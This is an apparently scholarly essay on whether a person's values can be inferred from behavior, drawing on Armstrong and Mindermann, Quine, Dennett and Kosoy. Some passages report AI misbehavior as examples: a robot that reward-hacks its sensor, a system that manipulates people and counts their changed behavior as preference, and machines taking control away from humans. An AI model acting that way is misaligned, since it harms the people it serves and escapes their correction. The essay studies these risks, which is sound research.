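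The analogy fails because laws act repeatedly within a single history, while a planner acts once on one reward function. In the equation L(C) = E, the laws also appear to act only once, on the initial conditions. But as another participant noted, laws take events to further events, so a single history contains many examples of the same laws at work. After one second the ball has fallen 5 meters and is moving at 10 meters per second. After two seconds it has fallen 20 meters and is moving at 20 meters per second, and after three it has fallen 45 meters and is moving at 30. The same laws take each state to the next, so a physicist can work out a rule from the first two seconds of the fall and check it against the third.

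To do this, she has to assume that the laws are the same at every moment. That is Hume's principle again, and she can't prove it. But it excludes laws that merely list the ball's positions second by second, and it lets her test the laws she proposes at every new moment.

A neighbor learns much less from the same assumption. The planner turns a whole reward function into a whole policy. However long he watches her, he sees only parts of one policy and never sees a reward function. Her mornings and evenings are repeated trials of her policy, not of her planner. Offering her $100 to skip her morning coffee doesn't change this, because the offer creates a new state in which her reward function already gives skipping coffee some score and her policy already specifies what she does.

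If he assumed that everyone on the street has the same planner and that only their wants differ, he would have many policies to study but no reward function to match with any of them, so he still couldn't work out how the planner turns rewards into policies. Kosoy's investigators would be no better off with their second and third species, whose biases might differ as well.

Someone who holds the induction view can reply that scientists often infer what they can't see. Astronomers know a good deal about the center of the Sun, though nobody has visited it. The neighbor could assume that people mostly do what they want, at least in familiar matters like breakfast, and then infer the coffee drinker's wants from her behavior. Like the astronomers, he would be combining an assumption with evidence to reach a conclusion about something hidden. But a wrong model of the Sun's interior leads to wrong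 predictions about how its surface vibrates, and astronomers can measure the vibrations. If the neighbor is wrong about how the coffee drinker's wants lead to her actions, he may still correctly predict every cup of coffee she drinks.

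## The view that it is worse, because evidence never changes the odds

### Angel general relativity

Armstrong explains the difference between physics and values with a joke theory. In an online post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, he proposes "angel general relativity", according to which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. Any observation that refuted general relativity would also refute the angel theory, so the two are equally falsifiable, but no observation could favor one over the other.

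He then explains why he won't get one. His theory just takes Einstein's equations and adds angels. Angels could push particles in countless ways, and only one of these matches the equations. If there were a million equally likely ways, angel general relativity would be only a millionth as probable as the claim that angels push particles at all. Anyone who starts by giving the two theories equal odds has already used the evidence for Einstein's equations to decide which angels to consider, which Armstrong compares to cheating. Occam's razor, the preference for simpler theories, therefore favors general relativity. But physicists hardly need the razor here, because someone who believed in the angels would calculate the same orbits.

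Armstrong argues that when several explanations of a person's preferences predict the same behavior, evidence never changes their relative probability. He also argues that the simplest explanation, for example that people are always fully rational, is not the one we want. Finally, he claims that a machine that acted on the wrong explanation could do enormous harm, whereas a physicist could use the angel theory safely.

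Armstrong's argument needs all three claims. The claim about relative probability can't show by itself that values are a worse case than physics, because it is as true of the angels as of the coffee drinker. It also wouldn't matter much that the odds never change if they were right from the start. If simplicity favored the weak-willed account of the coffee drinker by a million to one, the odds would stay there, and her friends could safely rely on them.

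A reader of the post pointed out an exception on the physics side. Suppose someone cares about angels and thinks moving a boulder tires them. She will leave boulders alone if she believes the angel theory and move them freely if she does not. No observation can help her decide, so her conduct depends entirely on her prior odds. The reader noted that she would even pay to stop anyone from tampering with those odds, although the tampering would not change any of her predictions.

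Physicists are not in her position, because they care about where the boulder goes. Anyone who wants to help the coffee drinker is in that position, because the explanations of the drinker's behavior disagree only about what the drinker wants and where she errs, which is what a helper needs to know.

### Tossing a coin and watching a neighbor

Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 60% of the time. Each head is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 times as probable on the second hypothesis, and each tail is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 times as probable. If 100 tosses give 60 heads, the combined likelihood ratio is

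1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰ ≈ 7.5

in favor of the biased coin. If 1,000 tosses give 600 heads, the ratio is the tenth power of this, about 556 million. The proportion of heads is the same, but the larger number of tosses turns a mild preference into near certainty.

Suppose that two neighbors, Ana and Ben, disagree about both the coin and the coffee drinker. Ana starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the coin is biased, and Ben with odds of 1 to 9. Ana also starts with odds of 9 to 1, and Ben with odds of 1 to 9, that the coffee drinker is weak-willed, as opposed to the sign-flipped account on which she loves coffee and thwarts herself every evening.

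| Observations | Ana on the coin | Ben on the coin | Ana on weak will | Ben on weak will |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 to 1 | 1 to 9 | 9 to 1 | 1 to 9 |
| 100 | 67 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 1 to 9 |
| 1,000 | 5 billion to 1 | 62 million to 1 | 9 to 1 | 1 to 9 |

After 1,000 tosses, Ben's wrong starting view hardly matters, but 1,000 mornings and evenings do not change his opinion of the coffee drinker at all.

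The odds stay fixed only between decompositions of the same policy. If nobody knows yet whether she drinks coffee on Sundays, watching her on a Sunday will count against some decompositions and in favor of others. Behavior can also change an observer's opinion about what she wants, as long as the observer already has an opinion about planners. Armstrong and Mindermann express this with a formula for the probability of a policy given a reward function:

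P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) P(p)

The sum runs over all planners. In their setting, P(π | R, p) is 1 if the planner p turns R into π, and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of her behavior given her wants is therefore the total probability of the planners that would turn those wants into that behavior. As they point out, the formula can't be evaluated until someone supplies P(p), the prior probability of each planner. Two observers who supply different priors can draw opposite conclusions from the same cup of coffee.

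### Why opinions merge about coins but not about wants

Ana and Ben came to agree about the coin because forecasters' opinions generally move closer together as they get more information. Vovk (2007), in *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*, traces this idea back at least to Bruno de Finetti in 1937 and credits the first general theorem about it to David Blackwell and Lester Dubins in 1962.

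Their theorem uses a strict measure of disagreement. Let P and Q be two people's probabilities for everything they might observe. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event D:

d(P, Q) = sup over D of |P(D) − Q(D)|

Ana starts with a probability of 0.9 that heads will make up 60% of all tosses in the long run, and Ben starts with 0.1. They don't disagree more about any other event, so the distance between their probability assignments is 0.8. After 1,000 tosses with 600 heads, that distance is about one in 60 million.

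The theorem's main condition, absolute continuity, is that any event with probability zero under Q also has probability zero under P. If this holds, the distance between the two people's forecasts of everything still to come shrinks to zero as observations accumulate. According to *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), this happens "P-almost surely", meaning with probability 1 under P.

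Someone who is certain that the coin is fair violates the condition. He gives probability zero to heads coming up 60% of the time in the long run, and after a million tosses with 600,000 heads he will still expect half of the next million to be heads. *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (2009) notes that forecasts merge only if this condition, absolute continuity, holds, and *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that it is essentially necessary. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) explains that, on the Bayesian reading, the theorem shows only that one forecaster believes the two forecasts will converge.

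Ana and Ben can satisfy the condition perfectly and still never agree about the coffee drinker. Suppose they both know that she has coffee either every morning or never, and both think she is equally likely to want coffee or to want to avoid it. But Ana thinks there is a 90% chance that the coffee drinker does what she wants and a 10% chance that she does the opposite. Ben reverses these percentages.

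Before the first morning, Ana gives a cup of coffee a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Ben's sum has the same terms in the opposite order, so he also gets 0.5. When they see the coffee drinker with a cup, both become certain that she will have one every morning, so their forecasts still agree. But they now disagree about what she wants. Both started at even odds, and Ana now gives 9 to 1 that the drinker wants her coffee, while Ben gives 9 to 1 that she wants to avoid it. Later cups won't change these odds, because both already expect every one of them.

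The theorem concerns forecasts of what people will observe. People who agree in their forecasts about the coin also agree about its bias, because the bias shows up as the long-run share of heads. But what the coffee drinker wants doesn't similarly show up as the long-run share of anything she does.

### A method that nobody can check

In the 2016 discussion of Kosoy's cooperative aliens, the AI alignment researcher Jessica Taylor pointed out that nothing corrects a mistaken account of someone's values. She concluded that programmers who only want to predict what people will do can start with a somewhat mistaken picture of human behavior, because failed predictions will show them what to repair. To write a program that extracts what people value, she thought, they would have to get cognitive science, the theory of rational decision and the choice of prior probabilities right on the first attempt.

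Kosoy agreed testing such a program would be very hard. She suggested using a powerful mathematical system to work out how the extracted values rank precisely described scenarios, though she admitted this would work only for simple ones. If the coffee drinker's extracted values ranked a month of headaches above a month without them, the programmers would know the program had failed. This is real feedback, but it depends on what the programmers already believe people want. That belief is a normative assumption, and the program was meant to find out what people want without one.

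Even the harm that results from the mistake does not expose it. Suppose a machine infers that the coffee drinker loves coffee at all hours and brings her some every evening, and she shouts at it to stop. The complete policy covers evenings on which machines bring coffee, so an observer who knows the policy already knew that she would shout. On the sign-flipped account, she is thwarting herself again by driving away the machine that brings her what she wants. That explanation is ridiculous, but her shouting is exactly as probable on this account as on the sensible one.

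*AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be fatal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a related argument about the goals that machines acquire in training. When a system has a wrong belief, its predictions fail and further training corrects the belief. But the system could have any of endlessly many consistent goals, and nothing corrects goals that fit the cases its trainers test and go wrong elsewhere. In a later online exchange, a defender of this argument said that reality "bites back" at false beliefs but not at wrong preferences. He argued that bad reasoning that spoils a system's astrophysics will probably spoil its economics too, but a system that cares less about people need not be any worse at astrophysics.

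Taylor asked whether an observer can discover a person's values, while MIRI asked whether a machine will come to share them. A machine might model exactly what the coffee drinker wants without being motivated to provide it. But both arguments depend on the point that a mistake about values need not cause a failed prediction.

A critic in the same exchange replied that a system in training gets corrected for whatever its trainers choose to penalize. If half of the examples test whether it treats people well, training penalizes bad conduct as much as bad astrophysics. This is a good reply about training, because trainers can supply the correction that is otherwise missing. It helps less with determining what people value, because the trainers' ratings are themselves human behavior. MIRI points out that human raters make systematic errors, so the best prediction of their ratings includes the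 errors. To remove them, someone has to decide which ratings are mistakes, which again requires inferring values from behavior.

Feedback becomes even less reliable when the observer can influence the person. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from their purchases that they like the products. In a more extreme example, a machine changes someone so thoroughly that she pursues goals it chose for her. Her behavior before and after the change fits the account that the machine has overridden her values, but it also fits the account that she is fully rational throughout and wants different things in the new circumstances. If the machine accepts the second account, it will count her new behavior as evidence that it is serving her well.

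### How much a wrong answer can cost

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved the theorem that Armstrong and Mindermann use to measure the possible harm. The theorem concerns machines that learn from a score that may be faulty. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot gets the highest possible score by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its sensor. The robot may be collecting a worthless score by staying there, but if it leaves to bake cakes, the score for cakes may be the faulty one and the shower's score correct. Armstrong and Mindermann compare a person's behavior to the faulty score because it is a distorted sign of what she wants.

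The proof pairs every reward function with its reverse. If the true reward R is between 0 and 1 at each of t steps, its reverse is 1 − R. The proof also reverses the fault in the sensor, so the robot receives the same scores in both cases and behaves the same way.

Let G be the total true reward that the robot earns under R. Under the reverse it earns t − G. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could earn under R. The highest total under the reverse is then t − m. The robot's regret is

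- M − G under R,
- (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m under the reverse.

These two add up to M − m, so at least one is half of M − m or more. If we choose R to make M − m as large as possible, then M − m is the greatest regret that any policy could have under any of the reward functions. So whatever the robot does, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible.

Suppose a machine looks after the coffee drinker for ten evenings and can't tell whether each cup helps or hurts her. If it serves coffee on all ten, its regret is either 0 or 10, while serving it on five gives a regret of 5 either way. No plan can guarantee less. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a similar result about the share of attainable value that a policy loses. In its example with two states, alternating between them loses half, and no policy does better in the worst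 case.

But the worst case may be unlikely. Suppose the machine is 90% sure that the coffee drinker wants to abstain in the evening. If it never serves her coffee, its expected regret is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1 evening out of ten, far less than 5. Everitt and colleagues did not find their theorem surprising, because the score has no connection with the true reward if every kind of fault is possible. They took this as a reason to state precisely how the two are related. Someone who holds the induction view can fairly reply that the theorem describes a machine that assumes nothing, and that no machine should be built that way.

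The bound also limits a cautious approach that Taylor suggested. Designers could consider a class of models of human irrationality, rather than commit to one, and look for an action that does some good under all of them. If the class includes every planner, the theorem rules out a good guarantee, so the designers would have to decide which planners to leave out.

Even a machine with sensible assumptions does more harm when evidence can't change its odds of being wrong. An engineer with a 10% chance of being wrong about a cable's strength can test more cables until the risk is negligible. If the machine has a 10% chance of being wrong about the coffee drinker, its expected regret remains one evening in ten even after years of watching her.

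The mistakes can be more ordinary than a reversal of everything a person wants. When a reader asked Armstrong for two sets of preferences that predict the same behavior but would lead a machine to act very differently, another reader suggested someone who drinks coffee and avoids heroin. On one account, she does not really want the coffee and drinks it because of some limitation or mistake. On another, her mistake is avoiding heroin. If she tried it, she would be happy and behave like someone who wanted it. Each account can fit everything she does, including what she would do if she tried the drug. A machine acting on the first account would help her drink less coffee, while one acting on the second would get her heroin.

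### Copying a person and improving on her

A machine that only copies the coffee drinker avoids this danger, because it doesn't have to infer what she wants. The regret bound applies to it too, because under some reward function copying her is at least half as bad as the worst thing it could do. But under that reward function her own behavior is just as bad, so she is no worse off than if she had acted for herself. The danger arises when the machine departs from her policy to do better than she does.

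Armstrong and Mindermann list several reasons why a designer might want a reward function rather than a copy of the person's policy. The machine may have to outperform people, work in new environments, or be easy for people to interpret. The second reason applies only in practice, where nobody has the complete policy. In their idealized setting, the designer has the complete policy, which already specifies what the person would do in new environments.

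Outperforming people is the important reason. A perfect copy of the coffee drinker would forget her dentist's appointments as often as she does, but most people who want a machine's help would want it to remember them. To improve on her behavior, the machine has to know which parts of it are mistakes. An engineer building a bridge doesn't have this problem, because she already knows what the bridge is for and needs physics only to predict whether it will stand.

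Armstrong and Mindermann observe that if a person is at all irrational, a machine that maximizes her reward function will do better by taking control away from her. The better the machine is at pursuing her supposed values, the more it can gain by making her choices for her. Which choices it takes over depends on the decomposition it uses. On the weak-willed account of the coffee drinker, it would take over her choices in the morning, when she drinks coffee against her wishes. On the account that she loves coffee and gives it up at night out of an exaggerated fear, it would take over her choices in the evening. On the fully rational account, it would leave all her choices to her.

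### Induction and anti-induction

Critics can accept everything so far and still deny that values are a special case, because evidence does not favor induction itself over its opposite. Someone who expects patterns to break might conclude that the next loaf of bread will poison him because every loaf so far has nourished him. When it doesn't, and a friend points out that his method has always failed, he can reply that this is a good reason to expect it to work next time. By his rule, every failure supports his method, just as by our rule every success supports ours. Evidence can favor one rule over the other only if someone has already adopted one of them to interpret it.

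This is the best objection to the view that values are worse, because the foundation of science also involves odds that evidence never changes. The usual reply is that evidence may be unable to refute the rule but can refute the predictions that follow from it. Someone who expects the pattern to break has to say when, and observers can test each date, just as they can test the grue hypothesis in 2100.

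The odds also shift against the whole family of such hypotheses. Suppose someone starts with even odds between "bread always nourishes" and "bread will turn poisonous one day". He divides the probability of the second hypothesis among the possible days, giving half to day 1, a quarter to day 2, an eighth to day 3, and so on. After ten days of good bread, only 1/1,024 of the second hypothesis's probability is left, so the odds are 1,024 to 1 that bread always nourishes.

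He could also spread the probability so that it runs out more slowly. If day n gets a share of 1/(n(n + 1)), a share of 1/11 is left after ten days and 1/1,001 after a thousand, so the odds rise only to 11 to 1 and then to 1,001 to 1. But the shares must add up to 1, so however he spreads them, the remainder must shrink toward zero.

The sign-flipped account of the coffee drinker can't fail on any day, so there are no possible days of failure over which to spread prior probability. The person who treated all histories of his breakfast oatmeal as equally likely couldn't learn from experience either, but that was because of his prior odds, and different ones would have let him learn. For two decompositions of one policy, the likelihood ratio is 1 whatever the prior odds, so evidence never changes the odds between them.

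*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* distinguishes two uses of Occam's razor. One is to choose between theories whose predictions have matched so far but may differ later, such as induction and the hypothesis that bread turns poisonous next week. The other is to choose between theories whose predictions will never differ, such as Einstein's and the angels'. Evidence can eventually correct a bad choice of prior odds in the first case, but not in the second.

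The reply does not solve Hume's problem. People have to decide whether to eat today's bread before anyone has tested it, when the odds between "bread always nourishes" and "bread turns poisonous today" are still the prior odds. The calculations also used Bayes's theorem, which someone determined to believe that patterns will break need not accept. If the objection is only that we rely on assumptions that the evidence does not supply, it applies equally to science and the study of values.

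But the two cases differ when someone chooses wrongly. The man who expected the bread to poison him sees that it has not. Even if he refuses to learn from this, everyone can see that his prediction failed. If Ben is wrong about what the coffee drinker wants, Ana has no failed prediction to show him.

Armstrong and Mindermann connect their theorem with a different argument of Hume's, that we can't conclude what ought to be from what is without some further assumption. In their version, "what is" means the person's behavior, "what ought to be" means her reward function, and the further assumption is about how her planner turns that reward function into behavior.

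## The view that there is no fact to find

Both sides so far have assumed that there is a fact about what the coffee drinker wants, and have disagreed about whether anyone can find it. On that assumption, if Ana thinks the drinker is weak-willed and Ben thinks she loves coffee and thwarts herself, at least one of them must be mistaken, even if nothing the drinker does can show which. But there may be no such fact, in which case neither Ana nor Ben is right or wrong.

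Philosophers call the absence of a fact indeterminacy, as opposed to underdetermination, where the available evidence doesn't settle what the fact is. Nobody knows what Shakespeare ate on his tenth birthday, and probably nobody ever will, but he ate something or went hungry, and a record of it could still turn up in an archive. There is no fact about what Hamlet ate on his tenth birthday, because Shakespeare didn't write it into the play and Hamlet has no life outside it.

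These cases are easy to tell apart because we know that Hamlet is fictional. Philosophers first debated the difference in a harder case, the meaning of foreign words.

### Rabbits and rabbit parts

In 1960 Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider has ever learned. A rabbit runs past and a local man says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "There's a rabbit", and tests her guess by pointing at other rabbits and asking "Gavagai?" The man agrees each time, and disagrees when she points at an owl. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* adds a second linguist, who suspects that these people think in terms of parts rather than whole animals, and so translates the word as "undetached rabbit part". The man's answers fit this translation equally well, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also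 undetached rabbit parts.

The obvious test is to point at the rabbit's ear, then at its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. If the man says yes, the first linguist will conclude that he is talking about the whole rabbit. But the second linguist can reply that the words they have been translating as "is the same as" really mean "is part of the same rabbit as", which is also true of the ear and the foot.

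Quine's student Donald Davidson gave a simpler example. Suppose "Rome" refers to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" is true of areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. "Rome is a city in Italy" is still true, because the two shifts cancel out. Reversing both the planner and the reward function cancels out in the same way.

Quine (1970), in *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation*, complained that readers had made too much of his example of translating "Gavagai" as "rabbit". The rival translations are true on the same occasions, so they differ about what the word refers to but not about whether the speaker has said something true. His main argument concerned whole sentences and started from physics.

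### From physics to translation

Quine addressed this argument to people who already accept that two physical theories can contradict each other and still agree about every possible observation. He gave no example, but Reichenbach's surveyor can serve as one. In theory A, her posts are ten meters apart, and in theory B, they are five meters apart and a universal force has shrunk her rod.

Suppose we accept theory A and meet a surveyor who speaks an unknown language. We can learn her observation sentences, such as the one she says when the rod fits ten times, by noticing what she is looking at. Her theoretical sentences, about lengths and forces, are harder because we can't point at what they describe. We have to guess, and Quine thought our guesses are ultimately justified only by the observation sentences matching up. But theories A and B imply the same observation sentences. One translator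 can therefore take her to believe that the posts are ten meters apart, and another that they are five meters apart and a force has shrunk her rod.

Showing her new measurements won't help, because the two theories agree about every measurement. Asking her won't help either, because we would have to translate her answer too. If she says that no force is distorting her rod, the second translator can take her word for "force" to cover only forces that distort some materials more than others.

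Our acceptance of theory A settles for us that the posts are ten meters apart, but it doesn't settle what the surveyor believes about them. Quine therefore called the indeterminacy of translation "additional" to the underdetermination of physics.

Quine considered whether we could choose between translations by their simplicity. Sometimes we can, and we probably can in the surveyor's case, since the second translator has to add a shrinking force to every statement about length. Sometimes both translations may be hopelessly roundabout. We might then credit the speaker with a theory we can refute, one we can't understand, or no coherent theory at all. Or two translations might each be a little awkward in different places and work about equally well overall. In that case, Quine said, translators would keep whichever one they happened to find first.

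Quine also denied that the answer was hidden in the speaker's brain. It is reasonable to expect a physical difference behind every real difference between mental states, but less so behind every distinction we can put into words. He doubted that the question of whether the speaker "really" believed A or B had any meaning.

Quine mentioned an example of Gilbert Harman's from mathematics, where the rival translations are easier to see. Mathematicians can define numbers as sets in more than one way. John von Neumann defined each number as the set of all smaller numbers, so 5 is {0, 1, 2, 3, 4} and 3 is a member of 5. Ernst Zermelo defined each number as the set containing only the number before it, so 5 is {4} and 3 is not a member of 5. Arithmetic works equally well either way. So "3 is a member of 5" is true on one translation into set theory and false on the other, and it is hard to imagine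 what discovering the right answer would be like. Quine conceded that the example is limited, because the sentence is nonsense until somebody defines numbers as sets.

### Chomsky's reply

The linguist Noam Chomsky replied to Quine in *Quine's Empirical Assumptions* (1968). On the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of his argument, everyone agrees that more than one theory will fit any set of data, but nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about tables and trees. Linguistics is a science too, so the existence of rival translations that fit everything a speaker does is no reason to think there are no facts about what the speaker means.

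Quine replied that Chomsky had missed the difference between the two cases. Once physicists have settled on a theory, that theory fixes all the truths about nature, but we can still translate a speaker in different ways. Quine also held that nothing happens in the world without some physical change, so if the whole physical truth leaves a question open, no fact could answer it.

Quine's argument has two premises. The first is that rival translations are compatible with the whole truth about nature, and the second is that whatever this truth leaves open is not a fact. Someone on Chomsky's side can accept the second premise and ask how Quine knows the first. He showed that rival translations can fit the same matches between observation sentences, but those matches are a small part of the truth about nature. Robert Kirk objected along these lines that Quine's argument works only if the matches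 are the only facts about translation. That assumption already implies indeterminacy, so the appeal to physics is unnecessary.

According to *Quine's Indeterminacy* (2014), Quine thought that a claim about what someone's word refers to means only that the translation belongs to a scheme that fits all the observable behavior. If that is all "correct" means, two schemes that fit equally well are equally correct, and there is no further fact about which one is right. If "correct" means anything more, one scheme may be right and the other wrong even if no one can tell which, and Chomsky is right that this is ordinary underdetermination. The dispute therefore depends more on what we mean by calling a translation correct than on how many translations fit the behavior.

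*Semantic Indeterminacy and Scientific Underdetermination* (Peterson 2022) describes critics who accept that rival translations exist but consider this harmless, since it is only scientific underdetermination in linguistics. *Determinacy of Translation* defends Chomsky's side by comparing translation to physics. No observation could rule out that space is Newtonian except when somebody tests it, but nobody infers that space is indeterminate between Newton's description and Einstein's. According to the essay, indeterminacy is even less credible in psychology, where we also have the first-person point of view. John Searle and others objected that Quine's argument applies to our own words too. If it is sound, there is no fact about whether I mean rabbits or rabbit parts when I say "rabbit", yet most people are sure they know which they mean.

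The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* points out a further weakness. A good translation has to preserve the links between sentences as well as their links to observations. For example, someone who accepts one sentence about forces is more likely to accept certain others, and a translation should make sense of that. Nobody knows whether two translations could preserve all these links and still disagree about what whole sentences say. Quine later called this kind of indeterminacy a "conjecture". *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* treats it as a matter of degree and suggests that the degree is not very high.

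According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quine thought that most statements about people's beliefs are made true or false by the state of their nerves, which also explains what they do. But he thought that a belief in the essential nobility of man, for example, may be hard to distinguish from lip service, and that in such cases there is no fact of the matter. His critics did not rule out that some questions about a mind have no answer, though he did not show that there are no facts about meaning at all.

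### Treating people as having preferences

Armstrong reaches a conclusion about values that is similar to Quine's. In an online post, *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, he writes that an agent's preferences are an interpretation we choose for some purpose, not a fact about the world.

He takes the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished several stances that people adopt to predict things. We take the physical stance toward a pot on the stove and apply the laws of nature. We take the design stance toward an alarm clock and assume it will do what it was built to do. Neither stance is much use against a chess computer. We do better to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and expect it to act accordingly. Dennett called this the intentional stance, and we judge it by whether its predictions come true.

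Dennett accepted that two interpretations of a person can attribute different beliefs and desires to her, yet predict her behavior equally well and better than any other. He thought that in such a case there is no deeper fact about which one is right, but he still held that the patterns in her behavior are real.

Dennett treated ties between interpretations as occasional, but under Theorem 1 they are permanent and universal, because every decomposition of a policy predicts exactly that policy. Armstrong therefore says that we need a reason other than predictive success to choose one. He wants to know a person's preferences in order to satisfy them, and an interpretation that predicts her behavior well may not help satisfy them.

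But we seem to predict people better when we understand what they want. Armstrong again appeals to evolution. People's goals, their ideas about their goals and their expectations of one another all developed together, so we can easily predict other people by imagining ourselves in their place. He compares this to the belief that Thor is angry, which comes more naturally to us than electromagnetism but is a far more complicated explanation of lightning. A machine without our instincts could predict us by other means. Armstrong thinks that even with all the world's video feeds and social science research, it could conclude that humans are fully rational and not be wrong.

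Armstrong's case is stronger than Quine's in one respect. Quine could only conjecture that rival translations fit all the relevant evidence, whereas Theorem 1 proves that rival decompositions fit the complete policy. But his case is no better than Quine's at showing that there is no fact to find, because the complete policy covers everything the coffee drinker would do and say in any situation but leaves out what goes on inside her. The theorem shows that her behavior doesn't fix her values. To conclude that nothing fixes them, Armstrong has to assume that nothing else about her could.

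Veedrac, a commenter on the post, challenged this assumption by comparing a reward function to a temperature scale. We can give hotter things higher numbers or lower ones, and the choice is arbitrary, but some things are still hotter than others. In the same way, Veedrac argued, the existence of many reward functions shows only that there are many ways to write down a person's preferences.

Davidson made a similar point about translation by comparing it to measuring temperature, which we can do in Fahrenheit or centigrade. He thought that rival interpretations of a speaker are no more alarming than the two scales, as long as the interpreter doesn't switch between them halfway. For example, if an interpreter takes "Rome" to refer to a place 100 miles south of Rome but doesn't adjust "is a city in Italy" to match, a true sentence becomes false.

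Anyone who wants to help the coffee drinker has to do something much like switching halfway. A translator uses a whole translation, but the helper takes only the reward function from a decomposition, discards the planner and tries to maximize the reward. If he uses the sign-flipped decomposition, he brings her coffee every evening. He would do no harm if he also kept the reversed planner and aimed for the lowest score. Using the flipped reward function without its planner is like reading a backwards thermometer as an ordinary one, and to avoid this he needs to know whether higher scores are better or worse for her.

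One can test a thermometer by putting it in boiling water, and Veedrac thought there was something comparable for people. In Veedrac's view, someone who would rather have a happy life than a life of pure agony really does like one more than the other, and anyone who denies it is wrong about the world. Armstrong replied that an outside observer would not see us as having any specific preferences in an objective sense, but that this didn't trouble him much, because we can define them to some extent by empathy and self-reflection. Veedrac then asked whether a superintelligent observer who understood consciousness completely would also fail to see any specific preferences in us.

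If feelings of liking and suffering are real, as almost everyone believes, such an observer would know something about the coffee drinker that is not in her policy. That knowledge might refute Ben, who thinks she longs for coffee every evening while she turns it down, but it would not settle every question about her values. A weak-willed person may enjoy her morning coffee very much and still want to give it up, and how good it tastes does not determine whether her enjoyment or her resolution should count for more.

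### Lapses and blunders

Armstrong's view helps to explain why he and Mindermann compared inferring values from behavior with Hume's step from "is" to "ought". The comparison looks wrong at first, because Hume's gap seems to lie between what people want and what others should do about it, rather than between how people act and what they want. A burglar's desire to get into a house, for example, is a fact about him, and we can state it without suggesting that anyone ought to let him in.

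The comparison makes more sense when applied to the planner. Calling the coffee drinker weak-willed implies that she goes wrong in the morning, and she can go wrong only by some standard, which the reward function supplies. Similarly, the moves recorded in a chess game could be a poor attempt to win or a good attempt to lose, so the record contains no blunders until someone adds that the players were trying to win.

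However, a parent who deliberately loses to a small child knows that she meant to lose. The record of the game doesn't show this, but nobody thinks we are free to decide it. So even if we can't tell from a list of someone's actions which were mistakes, we might be able to tell from something else about the person. Hume's argument supports the view that there is no fact only if "she wants to give up coffee" is a judgment about how she ought to live rather than a description of her state of mind, and in ordinary speech it is often a little of both.

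People often agree about one another's lapses, and Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share normative assumptions. Shared assumptions would explain the agreement whether or not they are true, so both Quine and Chomsky could accept this explanation.

### One person or a committee

Even if wants are facts, a person may not have a single consistent set of them. In the 2016 discussion of Kosoy's cooperative aliens, Paul Christiano said he didn't think even his own behavior fitted a rule that scores each state of affairs by how much he likes it. A person might be made up of processes with different goals. Her preferences might change over time or depend on which options are available. She might also have preferences about her own preferences, and arrive at different preferences depending on how her thinking happened to go. Christiano expected the truth to be messier than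 any of these possibilities.

Kosoy replied that she couldn't make sense of the world without real values that people pursue imperfectly. If there were no such values, she asked, what would it mean to call a choice right or wrong, or to say that life is better than death? She granted that it is hard to say exactly where a bias ends and a preference begins, but asked why we would call something a bias if there is no real difference. Denying that an answer exists even in principle seemed to her to amount to moral nihilism. She also pointed out that people who catch themselves in a bias usually say they did something stupid and should have done something else, not that they have no idea what they want.

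Christiano thought they must be talking past each other, since decisions could surely be right or wrong in his simple models too. He asked what Kosoy's method would find when applied to a committee. She answered that if the members cooperate well, their joint behavior will maximize a weighted average of what they each want. Cooperating well here means never settling for a plan when another would suit some members better and none worse.

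We can treat the coffee drinker as a committee of two. Her morning self likes coffee, and her evening self wants her to cut down. Suppose they score her options like this:

| | Morning self | Evening self |
|---|---|---|
| Large mug of instant coffee | 2 | −2 |
| Small espresso | 3 | −1 |
| No coffee | 0 | 0 |

Let the morning self have weight w and the evening self weight 1 − w. The espresso then scores 3w − (1 − w) = 4w − 1, the mug of instant coffee scores 2w − 2(1 − w) = 4w − 2, and no coffee scores 0. If she drinks the espresso, we can infer by Kosoy's method that w is at least 1/4. But if she drinks the instant coffee, no weights explain her choice, because both selves prefer the espresso, which scores one point more whatever w is.

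Christiano said that almost no real committee has reached an efficient compromise, so assuming that a committee has reached one avoids the difficulty. Kosoy responded with a model in which people choose badly because they have too little time to think. In her example, an agent takes a homeopathic pill when it is in a hurry and a conventional one when it has time to assess the evidence. Her method gives most weight to choices made after long deliberation, so it infers that the agent prefers the conventional pill even if it is nearly always in a hurry. Christiano doubted that the method could do this without working out how people would reflect and then letting that reflection run. He preferred to aim directly at the outcome of reflection.

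Their views had become closer than they may seem, because both now identified what a person really wants with what that person would choose after enough thought. This idea is attractive and gives "mistake" a clear meaning. But the coffee drinker's complete policy already includes what she would choose after ten years of reflection, so Theorem 1 still applies to it. Treating those choices as what she really wants assumes that reflection makes her more rational. Almost everyone would accept that, but it is harder to say which reflection counts. She might reach one conclusion after ten years of talks with her doctor and another after ten years with a coffee roaster. If her preferences depend on the route, as Christiano suggested, no fact about reflection in general will determine which conclusion shows what she really wants.

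Kosoy's argument also leaves out the possibility that lapses of will are like misspellings. No experiment would show how to spell a word, but a word can still be misspelled, because people have adopted a standard and the writer has departed from it. If lapses of will work the same way, it makes sense to call one a mistake even if there is no fact about it beyond the standard people have adopted. The drawback of this reply is that the two circles of friends who judge the coffee drinker differently would be like British and American spellers. Neither would be wrong about her, and if she asked which of them to believe, we could tell her only that they have different customs.

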